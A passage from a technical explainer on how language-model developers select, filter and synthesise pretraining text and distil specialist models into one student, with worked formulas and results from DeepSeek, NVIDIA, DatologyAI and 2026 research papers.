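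The shortage is worse in languages with less text online. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained small models on just 103 billion tokens, but still had to copy the selected Arabic text 5 times when keeping the best 20 per cent, and 10 times when keeping the best 10 per cent.

This suggests that the right threshold depends on the length of the training run, and newer results support that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divided its web text into 20 quality tiers with equal numbers of tokens, then kept only the top few and repeated them to fill a fixed budget. With a budget the size of the whole collection, keeping 3 tiers would mean reading each document almost 7 times, and keeping 9 would mean reading it just over twice. The top 3 tiers worked best in the smallest tests, and the top 6 in the largest. The real run was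 much longer than any of the tests, so it used the top 9, or 45 per cent of the web tokens.

This only appears to conflict with DataComp-LM, which found that datasets ranked much the same for small and large models, and that keeping the top 10 per cent of text beat keeping 15 or 20. DataComp-LM gave each larger model a proportionally larger pool, always with about 57 times as many tokens as the model would read, so text never became scarcer as training grew. A developer's supply of web text doesn't grow with the training run, so a threshold that wins in small experiments will probably be too strict for the final model.

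Developers can keep more text without giving up quality in three main ways. They can combine classifiers to find good pages that any single one would miss. They can sort pages into quality tiers, using a mediocre page once and an excellent one several times, whereas a simple threshold would discard the mediocre page. They can also have a model rewrite a poor page instead of discarding it.

None of these corrects the drift in subject matter, so developers use separate labels for that. Beam's in-house classifiers tag each document by topic and format, following an earlier scheme called WebOrganizer. A developer can then decide how much law or travel writing to include and pick the best pages within each topic. These proportions, known as the data mixture, can also be chosen automatically. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point to NVIDIA's Nemotron-CLIMB, which searches for the best mixture of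 domains.

The best mixture of sources also depends on how the web text is filtered. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and other curated sources, models trained on weakly filtered web text improved by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but the model trained on their own filtered dataset lost 1.2 points. Well-filtered web pages can therefore be better training text than reputable curated sources, at least on these tests, which covered code and maths only lightly.

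### Keeping out machine-written text

Developers also want to remove some text because of how it was made. The web now contains many product pages filled in from templates and articles generated in bulk. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports filtering out "batched auto-generated and templated content" to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models lose diversity and accuracy by training on their predecessors' unselected output. DeepSeek doesn't explain how the filter works, how much it removed or whether it improved the resulting models. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI had the broader aim of removing all text generated by language models.

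Templated pages are the easier target, because they share long stretches of wording. The duplicate filter used for FineWeb shows how a program can find them without a language model. It computes 112 numerical fingerprints from each document's five-word sequences and arranges them in 14 groups of 8. Two documents with similarity s (the share of sequences they have in common) agree on any one fingerprint with probability s. The filter treats them as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints match in at least one group, which happens with probability

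P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

P is almost 1 for documents that are 90 per cent alike, about 0.77 at 75 per cent, and 0.05 at 50 per cent. A template with a few changed names will usually be caught, while a freshly generated article will pass because it shares few five-word sequences with any other page.

Quality classifiers may make that second problem worse. In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment, the documents that gained higher scores were web pages rewritten by a language model. The rewriting changed both style and authorship, so this doesn't prove that classifiers score machine writing higher as such. But generated articles are often tidy and encyclopaedic, so a strict filter could easily raise their share of the training text. A developer who wants to keep them out needs a separate detector, which will also remove some human writing.

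Developers don't need to reject a page just because a model wrote it. Su and colleagues deliberately added 1.9 trillion model-written tokens to Nemotron-CC. They knew which model wrote the text and which web pages it came from, and they could limit how much of it a successor would be trained on. A developer doesn't have this information about an unlabelled article from a crawl.

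## Writing training text with models

Nemotron-CC contains 1.9 trillion tokens written by models, all based on web pages. Other synthetic text starts from an exam question, a list of topics or just an instruction to write a function. The less information the source provides, the more the model has to rely on what it learned in training, including any mistakes.

| Method | What goes in | What the model does | Typical check | What it can add |
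|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A web page | Rewrites it in another style | Light filtering | Another version of the same facts |
| Questions and answers | A page, or one statement from it | Writes questions that the text answers | Format checks, or a model's verdict | Practice in recalling a fact |
| Added reasoning | A question with a known answer | Writes out the steps | Comparison with the answer | Steps that people usually leave out |
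| Topic lists | Topics, concepts or personas (invented people) | Writes a chapter or an exercise | Duplicate removal, syntax checks, a model's verdict | Coverage of chosen subjects |
| A trained generator | A document from the corpus | Writes a related document | Measurements on samples | Links between documents |

### Rephrasing a page

A 2024 method called WRAP made rephrasing popular. It used a fairly small model to rewrite web pages in more useful formats, and the question-and-answer format worked best. WRAP sped up pretraining more than threefold, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. The paper lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have since reported using rephrasing heavily or benefiting from it.

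A developer who runs short of good text can repeat it or have a model rewrite it. DatologyAI compared these options by training models of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. A model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of selected web text averaged 45.5 per cent over 14 benchmarks. One trained on them once, plus a rewritten version, averaged 49.2. Rewriting a random sample of pages instead of the selected ones gave 48.6, even though the random pages contained facts that the selected ones lacked.

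In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models to answer questions such as how much of the training mix should be rewritten text. They had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite unfiltered web pages, either as clear, well-organised English or as questions and answers, then measured how well new models predicted English text from a range of other sources. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on ordinary web pages. But at larger data budgets, a mix of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages reached the same prediction error as web pages alone with a fifth to a tenth of the tokens. In a finer search, the best share of rewrites was around 30 per cent.

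The speed-up needs some care, because it depends on where you measure it. The researchers fitted the same kind of curve as Microsoft AI did for its ladder of models, but with the number of training tokens D in place of computing power:

L(D) = B / D^β + E

They estimated that E, the error that would remain however long training went on, is lower for the one-third mix than for web pages alone. If that's right, the speed-up grows without limit, because the mix eventually reaches lower errors than web pages alone ever could. But the estimate comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters, trained on at most 200 billion tokens, and the advantage of synthetic text seemed to shrink as models got larger.

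Rewriting unfiltered pages also cleans them up, so a developer who already filters well would probably gain less. DatologyAI's test on selected pages suggests that some gain remains.

DatologyAI's full method combines several kinds of rewriting. The company trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens, of which 40 per cent were synthetic. Its own data gave an average score of 63.7 per cent, compared with 61.1 for the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, 58.4 for WRAP-style questions and answers, and 56.6 for a baseline of lightly cleaned web text with nothing synthetic. However, the company rewrote pages it had selected with its own methods, so the comparison measures its selection as well as its rewriting.

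### Turning text into questions and answers

People mostly use language models by asking them things, but DatologyAI estimates that under 2.7 per cent of web text is conversational. Question-and-answer text might therefore help just by matching the format of later use. To test this, the company increased the share of naturally occurring conversation in the training mix. Raising it from 3.67 to 20 per cent increased the average score from 43.2 to 44.0, and raising it to 50 per cent added only another 0.1. Format therefore explains some of the benefit of question-and-answer text, but probably not much.

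Training on questions can also give a model practice in recalling facts. Qwen3 wrote short-answer and multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia for Nemotron 3 Ultra. To measure their effect, NVIDIA added them to the last 100 billion tokens of training for a much smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano. Nano's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 40.2 to 50.2 per cent.

Many questions generated this way are too easy. *Autodata* (2026) describes a system that writes questions from research papers and tries each one on a weak and a strong model. It accepts a question if the strong model can usually answer it and the weak one can't. The system needed an average of 6.59 rounds of writing and testing for each accepted question. In 80 per cent of the failed rounds the weak model did too well, and in 13 per cent the strong model couldn't answer reliably either. The extra rounds made the questions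 harder. The weak model scored 22 points lower on the accepted questions than on questions generated from the same papers by a simpler method.

### Writing out the reasoning

Authors often leave out steps that they expect readers to fill in. A model can add them, as Qwen3 did for Ultra's questions about moral scenarios. A known final answer gives some protection against bad reasoning.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to show a model several ways of solving the same problem before RL. The researchers started with Llama 3.2 3B and 7,473 school maths problems. They took up to 64 approaches from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into smaller ones. The model made 128 attempts at each problem with each approach. A program discarded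 attempts with the wrong final answer, and a separate reward model picked the one that best followed the approach. The researchers then trained the same Llama model on the 7,112 problems that remained, and afterwards applied RL with GRPO.

The benefit showed up mainly when the model could try many times. Before any training, it solved an average of 46.3 per cent of problems on six harder maths benchmarks at least once in 64 attempts. RL alone reduced this to 44.2 per cent, presumably because the model came to rely on a few methods. With 16 approaches per problem in the mid-training data, the figure after RL was 48.1 per cent. Before RL, mid-training on 64 approaches per problem hardly changed accuracy on a single attempt, raising it from 11.1 to 11.5 per cent. STaR, an older method that trains a model on its own correct solutions without asking for variety, reached 13.0 per cent.

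RRV and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why variety should help RL. Suppose the model gives one next token a probability of 1 − ε, leaving only ε for everything else. If that token appears in an attempt with advantage A, one update with step size η changes its probability by about ηAε². If the model instead divides its probability equally among N plausible tokens, the change is about

ηA × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)

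With ε = 0.01, the first expression gives 0.0001 × ηA. With four equally likely tokens, the second gives 0.1875 × ηA, nearly 2,000 times as much. A model that is almost certain how to continue can therefore learn very little from success or failure at that point, while one with several likely continuations can shift probability between them.

Two further comparisons support the idea. After RL, a model trained on 463 problems with 16 solutions each scored about 7 per cent higher, in relative terms, than one trained on 7,408 problems with one solution each. Variety helped only when the final answers were right. A model trained on solutions that followed the approaches but ended in wrong answers did worse on all six benchmarks than one trained with RL alone. The models were small, and the method wasn't entirely self-sufficient because the reward model came from outside.

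### Starting from a topic list

A model can also write from a list of subjects with no source document. The open dataset Cosmopedia contains over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, which a Mixtral model wrote from web-derived prompts on chosen topics. Most of the gain from training on such text may come from packing more facts into fewer tokens, rather than from knowledge the writing model adds. DatologyAI found that a model trained on a smaller model's summaries of web pages averaged 46.7 per cent, against 47.1 for Cosmopedia and 45.5 for repeated web text.

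Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic textbooks were clearly worse than models trained on web pages. When textbooks made up one-third of the training data, the models overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two-thirds textbooks stayed behind.

A topic list works better where there is a skill to practise. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA extracted 91 programming concepts from HumanEval, a benchmark of Python problems. GPT-OSS-20B then wrote up to five problems for each set of one to four concepts. The number of possible sets is

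91 + 4,095 + 121,485 + 2,672,670 = 2,798,341

and five problems for each makes almost exactly the 14 million problems that NVIDIA reports. So a short list can produce an enormous dataset, although every problem still draws on the same 91 ideas.

GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 23 million solutions to these problems. NVIDIA discarded any that imported extra software packages or weren't valid Python, which left 15 million. Valid Python can still give the wrong answer, so this check is much weaker than running the code against tests.

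With even less guidance, models repeat themselves. NVIDIA tried prompts as bare as "Write a function" and got many near-copies. GPT-OSS-120B gave each problem a title of five to eight words, and removing problems with matching titles was an effective fix. Another option is to add random details to the prompts, as NVIDIA did with personas, letters and logical connectives for formal logic problems.

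### Training a generator on the corpus itself

All these methods use an existing model that has learned from other data. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could produce useful text from its own corpus alone. They found pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. They then took a model already pretrained on the corpus and trained it to predict one document in a pair from the other. They gave this model documents from the corpus, had it write new ones, and trained a fresh model on the real and generated text together.

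Their explanation is that related documents share an underlying concept, c. Predicting one from the other then means

p(d₂ | d₁) = Σ p(d₂ | c) × p(c | d₁)

with the sum running over all possible concepts. The generator has to work out what d₁ is about and then write something else about it. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately and never asks for this.

The researchers compared three models at each scale, all trained on the same number of tokens. The first was trained on a limited set of real documents, repeated about 20 times. The second was trained on fewer repetitions of that set, plus a single pass through model-generated text. The third had access to far more real text. The scores are average accuracy on question-answering tests.

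| Model and training length | Limited real text | Generated text | Repetition only | With generated text | With far more real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion | 75 billion | 47.66 | 49.98 | 53.20 |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 125 billion | 55.35 | 56.19 | 57.08 |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 250 billion | 58.29 | 59.61 | 60.55 |

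Generated text gave 42, 48 and 58 per cent of the improvement that extra real text gave. The differences in the two larger runs are small, so the rise may not be a real trend. The 6-billion-parameter model scored higher with generated text than with extra real text on one of the school science tests, which looks like noise. The researchers had only 482 billion tokens of real text for the longer runs, about ten times the limited set, although a smaller test suggested that this made little difference.

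The experiment was nearly self-contained. Yang and colleagues used no outside model to write or explain anything, but they used a small Qwen3 model to find the related pairs.

### What Nemotron's gains measure

NVIDIA has reported some of the largest gains from synthetic pretraining text. For Ultra, it took questions from the training portions of many public benchmarks, but not the test portions, and had models write new ones of the same kind and difficulty, often with the relevant knowledge or reasoning attached. To test these questions, its legal texts and questions, and the factual questions, NVIDIA trained partly finished models for another 100 billion tokens. The table includes a similar test from the Nemotron 3 Super project for comparison.

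| Added text | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-seeded questions | GPQA (hard science questions) | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| Benchmark-seeded questions | MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Benchmark-seeded questions | Code, average | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Benchmark-seeded questions | Common sense | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| Benchmark-seeded questions | Maths, average | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Factual questions | SimpleQA, as multiple choice | 40.2 | 50.2 |
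| Legal texts and questions | LegalBench, over 100 legal tasks | 64.6 | 74.7 |
| Super's questions, seeded from MMLU's auxiliary training set | MMLU | 77.2 | 77.5 |

It is unclear how much of this is new ability and how much is familiarity with the tests. The GPQA result looks suspicious. Its questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent, and the model started only about 6 points above that. Yet it scored 64.8 on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question and also covers plenty of science. My guess is that it had more relevant knowledge than its first GPQA score showed, and that the new questions partly taught it to use that knowledge in this kind of test.

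The legal gain is also hard to interpret. One of the datasets has LegalBench in its name and trains the model to recognise particular types of contract clause. Others train it to identify whether a passage defines a term, or which of seven functions a paragraph of a court decision serves. A model could improve at these narrow exercises without getting better at, say, advising a tenant. NVIDIA's test of factual recall has a similar problem, since the company turned SimpleQA into multiple choice, a format that some of the new training questions also used.

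However, the questions seeded from MMLU's own auxiliary training set raised the MMLU score by only 0.3 points, which suggests that copying a test's format is not enough. Perhaps the model had already learned that format during nearly 25 trillion tokens of training. That would fit with the biggest gains appearing where a model had the least training. The seeded questions also improved code and common-sense scores, though only by a point or two.

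Learning a task's form can be useful in itself, for example to someone who needs a model to sort thousands of contract clauses. To separate the explanations, a developer could test the same knowledge in a format missing from the new data, or leave some types of legal task out of the training set and see whether the model still improves on them. I expect that some, but not all, of the ten-point gains would disappear under such a test.

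### Where rewriting can add information

There's a limit to what rewriting can add. Let W be the facts about the world, X the source text, G the writing model and Y the rewritten text. If I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X, G)

A model's rewrite of a source can't contain more information about the world than the source and the model contain together. This is a version of the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If neither the source nor the model contains last month's court ruling, no prompt will produce it except by luck. An outside check, such as a known answer or a program's test results, can add information that the model lacked.

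A stronger model can add its own knowledge to the training text it writes. DatologyAI had Llama 3.1 8B write continuations of partial web documents. A model trained on 10 billion real tokens and 10 billion tokens of these continuations scored 46.2 per cent, the same as one trained on 20 billion real tokens. But Llama had itself been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so the continuations could have contained knowledge from elsewhere.

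Rephrasing seems to make little use of such knowledge. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rewrote text better than a 3-billion one, but the 70-billion version was no better than the 8-billion one and was worse at producing clear prose for training. In DatologyAI's comparison of four model families, the rewriter with the lowest benchmark scores produced the most useful text.

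Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit of restating a known fact to a weakness in how language models learn. A model that reads "A is B" often fails to conclude that "B is A", so a text that states the relation in reverse can teach it something the original only implied. This matters most for obscure facts, which may appear online in a single sentence, while popular ones appear in hundreds of wordings. Rewriting can supply some of the missing versions.

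Written-out reasoning works in a similar way. The steps of a proof follow from its premises, so strictly speaking, they add no information, but a model trained on the steps doesn't have to discover them.

### Invented facts, uniform style and cost

A model can also add false information. For example, Yang and colleagues gave their generator an online discussion of San Diego coffee houses that criticised Café Lestat for its poor espresso. The generator wrote an article that called Café Lestat "by far" a stand-out with amazing baristas, and added figures for the number of coffee shops in the city.

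Automated fact-checking found errors in 15.1 per cent of generated documents in the smallest experiment, 8.7 per cent in the longer run with a model of the same size, and 6.5 per cent with the larger model, compared with 1.8 per cent of real documents. Benchmark scores still rose, so the useful material evidently outweighed the errors on those tests. But the scores wouldn't show whether a model had learned false claims, for example about San Diego.

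Using a model to check training text helps less than it might seem. For Super's multiple-choice questions, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V3 answer each one several times and kept only the answers that agreed with the majority. This catches occasional mistakes, but a model that has learned something false will give the same wrong answer every time. For the economics questions, a model also checked each question and answer for accuracy, but this check has the same weakness wherever the writing and checking models have learned the same error.

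A single model given a single prompt also produces text that sounds alike. Kang and colleagues found a slightly narrower vocabulary in synthetic text than in web text, which may be one reason mixing the two works better than using rewrites alone. In DatologyAI's longer runs, models trained with only question-and-answer rewrites improved early and then levelled off, while models trained with many styles kept improving.

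The computation required depends mostly on the sizes of the rewriter and the successor. Reading or writing a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes 6. An 8-billion-parameter rewriter therefore needs about 32 billion operations to read one token and write another. Training Ultra, which has 55 billion active parameters, on the new token takes about 330 billion. Rewriting adds about 10 per cent to the operations needed to train on that text, although writing uses chips less efficiently than training does. A 70-billion-parameter rewriter adds 85 per cent. For a successor of only 1 billion parameters, even the 8-billion-parameter rewriter uses about five times as many operations as training on the result.

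Strict selection can take far more compute than writing only the text that is kept, because most attempts are discarded. RRV and colleagues' procedure implies about 60 million attempts for at most 455,000 solutions, or more than 130 attempts for each solution kept. A developer can, however, reuse good synthetic text to train several successors.

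## Teaching a successor from the outputs of other models

The simplest way to pass on a skill is to train one model, the student, to reproduce a strong model's successful attempts at problems. The strong model is called the teacher, and discarding its failed attempts is called rejection sampling.

The number of attempts matters. If the teacher solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

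1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a teacher solves a problem one time in ten, it has a 34 per cent chance of solving it at least once in four attempts and an 81 per cent chance in 16. With few attempts, many hard problems drop out of the training data because they have no correct solution, and the student trains mostly on easy ones. This is presumably why NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write four solutions to most science problems and 16 to the more difficult ones when it built a maths and science specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

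A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked the maths and science answers. NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4 write ten solutions to each programming problem and removed those that didn't compile, which is a much weaker check than marking the answers.

The specialist trained on 40 billion tokens, mostly solutions of this kind, and then had some reinforcement learning (RL). Its score on Apex Shortlist, a set of hard maths problems, rose from 68.9 to 85.4, just below the 85.5 of its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, it rose from 84.5 to 92.5, passing its teacher's 88.0. A student can outscore its teacher partly because its training data leaves out the teacher's wrong attempts. The later RL also contributed, so these scores don't show how much of the gain came from imitation.

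### Why imitation gets worse as answers get longer

During this kind of training, the student predicts each token from text that a successful teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. One odd choice can put it in a position that never came up in training, where it is more likely to choose badly again. Researchers call this exposure bias. Rejection sampling probably adds to it by removing attempts with serious mistakes. Some examples of recovery remain because reasoning models correct themselves in writing, but they show recoveries from the teacher's mistakes, which differ from the student's.

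Suppose a student slips at one token in a thousand and writes a 1,000-token answer. If it always recovers at once, it writes one bad token on average. If it never recovers, every token after the first slip is also bad, and the average rises to about 368.

Researchers who train robots by imitation met this problem long ago. A 2011 method called DAgger lets the learner act, then asks an expert what it should have done in each situation it reached. Lambert explains that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length under plain imitation, but grows only in proportion to the length with DAgger. He treats this as only an analogy for language models, because their training compares probabilities rather than simply counting right and wrong moves.

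### Two ways to measure the gap between models

To apply the same idea to language models, a developer needs a measure of how far the student is from the teacher at each token. Call the student's probabilities for the next token p and the teacher's q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes in two directions:

forward KL = Σ q(x) × ln(q(x) / p(x))

reverse KL = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Each sum runs over every possible next token x. Both sums are zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The forward version weights each term by the teacher's probability for x, and the reverse version weights it by the student's.

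Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with a student at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a teacher at (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The third token adds nothing to either sum, because the models agree on it:

reverse KL = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.7) = 0.659 − 0.254 = 0.405 nats

forward KL = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) = −0.220 + 0.593 = 0.373 nats

(A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

The two numbers are close here, but they come apart when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Imagine a teacher that rates two ways of starting a proof as equally good and a third as almost certainly wrong, with probabilities (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001). Compare two imperfect students:

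| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.68 |

The first student, which keeps both good openings but picks the bad one a fifth of the time, has the lower forward KL. The second has almost lost one good opening but hardly ever picks the bad one, and it has the lower reverse KL. Training with forward KL therefore encourages a student to cover everything the teacher might write, while training with reverse KL encourages it to stay with outputs the teacher gives high probability.

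A one-in-five chance of a bad step would be ruinous in a long answer, while losing one of two good methods often does little harm. However, losing methods reduces the variety that later RL benefits from.

### From imitation to on-policy distillation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's text already minimises the forward KL, though its formula doesn't mention it. SFT lowers the average of −ln p(x) over the tokens the teacher wrote, and that average splits in two:

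−Σ q(x) ln p(x) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) + Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x))

The first part on the right is the teacher's own uncertainty, which training the student can't change. The second is the forward KL.

On-policy distillation changes who does the writing. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and gives its own probabilities at every position. Because the text now comes from the student, the student's probabilities do the weighting, and training minimises the reverse KL added up over the whole answer:

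L = average over the student's answers of Σₜ KL(student ‖ teacher, at position t)

In the cheapest version, the developer looks only at the token yₜ that the student actually wrote and gives it the advantage

Aₜ = ln q(yₜ) − ln p(yₜ)

In the three-token example, the first token gets ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10, the second gets +0.85 and the third gets 0. Training therefore makes the first token less likely and the second more likely. The average of the three numbers, weighted by how often the student picks each token, is −0.405, which is the negative of the reverse KL.

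Existing RL software can use this advantage in place of the one that GRPO computes from a group of scores. Under GRPO, when a verifier gives only a final score, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Here each token gets its own, so a 10,000-token answer yields 10,000 pieces of feedback. A failed attempt can still be useful, because the teacher may rate its tokens highly up to a certain line and poorly only after that. The developer also doesn't need a verifier, but the student learns to match the teacher even where the teacher is wrong.

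The extra computing is modest. A teacher the same size as the student adds about a quarter to the operations needed to write each token and train on it, but distillation can work with far fewer attempts. NVIDIA used 8,192 attempts per training step in its main RL run, 16 for each prompt. For distillation it used 1,024 prompts per step with one attempt each, and found that more attempts per prompt didn't help. That is an eighth as many attempts per step, but the total computing also depends on the number of steps and the length of the attempts, which NVIDIA capped at 192,000 tokens in distillation and 64,000 in RL. Training the teacher takes additional computing.

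The student and teacher have to split text into the same tokens, or their probabilities can't be compared token by token. Lambert gives this as part of the reason the method has caught on mainly within companies' own model families.

### How DeepSeek merged its specialists

DeepSeek made this the last big stage of training for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company first trained specialist models in areas such as maths, coding, tool use and following instructions. Each began with SFT on examples from its field, then went through RL with GRPO and rewards designed for that field. DeepSeek also trained specialists to reason at different lengths by varying the penalty for long answers.

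It then merged more than ten of these teachers into one student by minimising

L = Σᵢ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacher i)

where wᵢ is the weight given to teacher i. The student writes answers to all kinds of prompts, and the relevant specialist guides each one, so the maths teacher handles maths problems and the coding teacher handles programming.

For the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek used mixed RL, in which a single model is trained on every kind of task together. Distillation replaced that stage completely. DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes from mixed RL or from averaging the specialists' parameters. It also lets each team in a large organisation improve its own specialist without affecting the others.

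DeepSeek compared the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary and computed the whole sum at each position. The version that looks at one token per position takes less compute and is right on average, but it is very noisy, and DeepSeek found that noise of this kind often made training unstable. In the three-token example, the average advantage is −0.405 and the standard deviation is 0.88, more than twice the size of the average. One time in ten, the student picks the third token, the advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that position. With the whole sum, the student's text still varies from one attempt to the next, but the feedback at any given position no longer depends on which token the student picks there.

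A teacher's full set of probabilities is difficult to store. DeepSeek's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so a teacher produces that many numbers at every position. At two bytes per number, a million-token answer would take at least 200 gigabytes for one teacher. DeepSeek instead saves the teacher's last hidden state, which is a much shorter list of numbers. The model's final layer, the prediction head, uses it to compute a score for every token. If each hidden state held 8,000 numbers, the same answer would take only 16 gigabytes. During training, DeepSeek passes the saved states through the teacher's prediction head to recover the full set of probabilities. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so that it loads each head only once per batch and never holds more than one in the chip's memory.

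Other jobs on DeepSeek's chips can interrupt the student partway through an answer. If DeepSeek restarted each interrupted answer from the beginning, short answers would be more likely to finish, and the student would gradually learn to write less. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the student writes it and resumes from the last one.

### Two rounds of merging for Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA merged specialists for a similar reason. As it added more kinds of task to mixed RL, each kind made up a smaller part of every batch, and it found them harder to balance. Unlike DeepSeek, NVIDIA merged twice. After the first merger, it trained some new specialists starting from the merged model and kept others from the first round for the second merger. In areas without a specialist, the model from before the mergers served as the teacher, which presumably helped keep the merged model from getting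 worse there.

| Test | Before merging | After round 1 | After round 2 | Specialist | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad maths) | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
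| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The merged model scored higher than its specialist on Terminal Bench. NVIDIA found that it was much better at the data science tasks in particular, a skill it may have learned from the teacher for office work.

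The specialist for the test in the last row was the one trained on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's solutions, and five-sixths of its advantage did not carry over to the student. NVIDIA attributes this to the student rarely producing the lines of reasoning that the specialist had learned from DeepSeek. On-policy distillation scores only what the student writes, so it cannot reinforce a good idea that never appears in the student's attempts.

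NVIDIA partly fixed this problem for office work and web search by giving the student a brief SFT warm-up before merging, using the kind of examples the specialists had trained on. After merging, the student scored 46.7 on GDPval with the warm-up and 35.3 without it, and 44.4 and 33.0 on BrowseComp. Some of that gain may have come directly from the extra examples. The warm-up made little difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the student scored 26.7 with it and 26.3 without it. Brief SFT can apparently teach a student to work in the teacher's style, so that the teacher's feedback becomes useful, but it can't replace 40 billion tokens of worked solutions.

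NVIDIA also tried comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary, as DeepSeek did, and over only the most likely tokens. Neither improved the results in preliminary experiments, and both did worse than the one-token version on some tests, including Terminal Bench. The company suspects that a teacher's probabilities become unreliable on text unlike its own, so matching all of them copies a lot of noise.

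The two findings may be compatible. Using the full vocabulary measures the teacher's preferences more precisely, which helps only where those preferences are worth copying. NVIDIA had developed many of its specialists in parallel, with their own SFT data, so those specialists may have been further from the student than DeepSeek's were. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the two versions on the same large model with teachers at different distances.

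### When a good teacher gives bad advice

Researchers studied this problem directly in smaller experiments in 2026. In *Distill What You Trust*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that merging usually assigns one teacher to a whole answer. But a prompt may ask for a derivation, a program to check it and a result in a particular format, and a maths specialist may not be a reliable teacher for the last two.

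They compared each specialist with the model it had started from. At every token, they measured how far RL had shifted the specialist's preferences, and gave more weight to teachers that had moved further than usual. If ρₖ is the size of teacher k's shift at this token and μₖ its average shift on a sample of prompts, the weight is

wₖ = (ρₖ / μₖ)^γ / Σⱼ (ρⱼ / μⱼ)^γ

where γ is a setting that controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. They divide by the average because some specialists change more than others everywhere. On maths prompts, the raw shift was 6.33 for the coding specialist and only 4.08 for the maths one. If their averages were, say, 7 and 3.5, the adjusted scores would be 0.90 and 1.17, and the maths specialist would get more weight.

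The researchers tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model with three teachers. Each score below is the average of the results for maths, code and following instructions.

| Method | Prompts that need one skill | Mix including prompts that need two |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Equal weight for every teacher | 28.0 | 27.7 |
| One teacher per prompt, chosen by its label | 30.2 | – |
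| Weights that change from token to token | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| Using the right specialist for each test | 30.5 | 30.5 |

Averaging the three specialists' parameters gave 26.7, which supports DeepSeek's reason for preferring distillation. Labels work as well as the new method when every prompt clearly belongs to one field, so the method's benefit is limited to mixed or unlabelled prompts. The method detects where training changed a specialist, but it doesn't distinguish useful changes from the large changes that would come from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

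Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) controlled what both models knew in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*. They trained models from scratch to plan in invented worlds, such as a fantasy alchemy world where each item has its own recipes. When the tasks were long and the training data contained many poor plans, distillation from an ideal teacher worked in a wider range of conditions than GRPO. GRPO rewards or penalises a whole attempt, so it also reinforces bad steps in successful attempts and discourages good steps in failed ones.

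But when the teacher's recipes differed from the student's, even a highly accurate teacher could damage the student's existing abilities without fully teaching it the new recipes. Such a teacher treats correct steps from the student's own recipes as mistakes. Merging several teachers worked when their ways of planning were compatible, but caused severe forgetting when they had nothing in common.

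This fits NVIDIA's experience with Humanity's Last Exam. On-policy distillation seems good at passing on habits, such as when to search, stop or admit ignorance, but poor at passing on knowledge that the student lacks altogether. These invented worlds are very simple, though, and small models may forget more easily than large ones.
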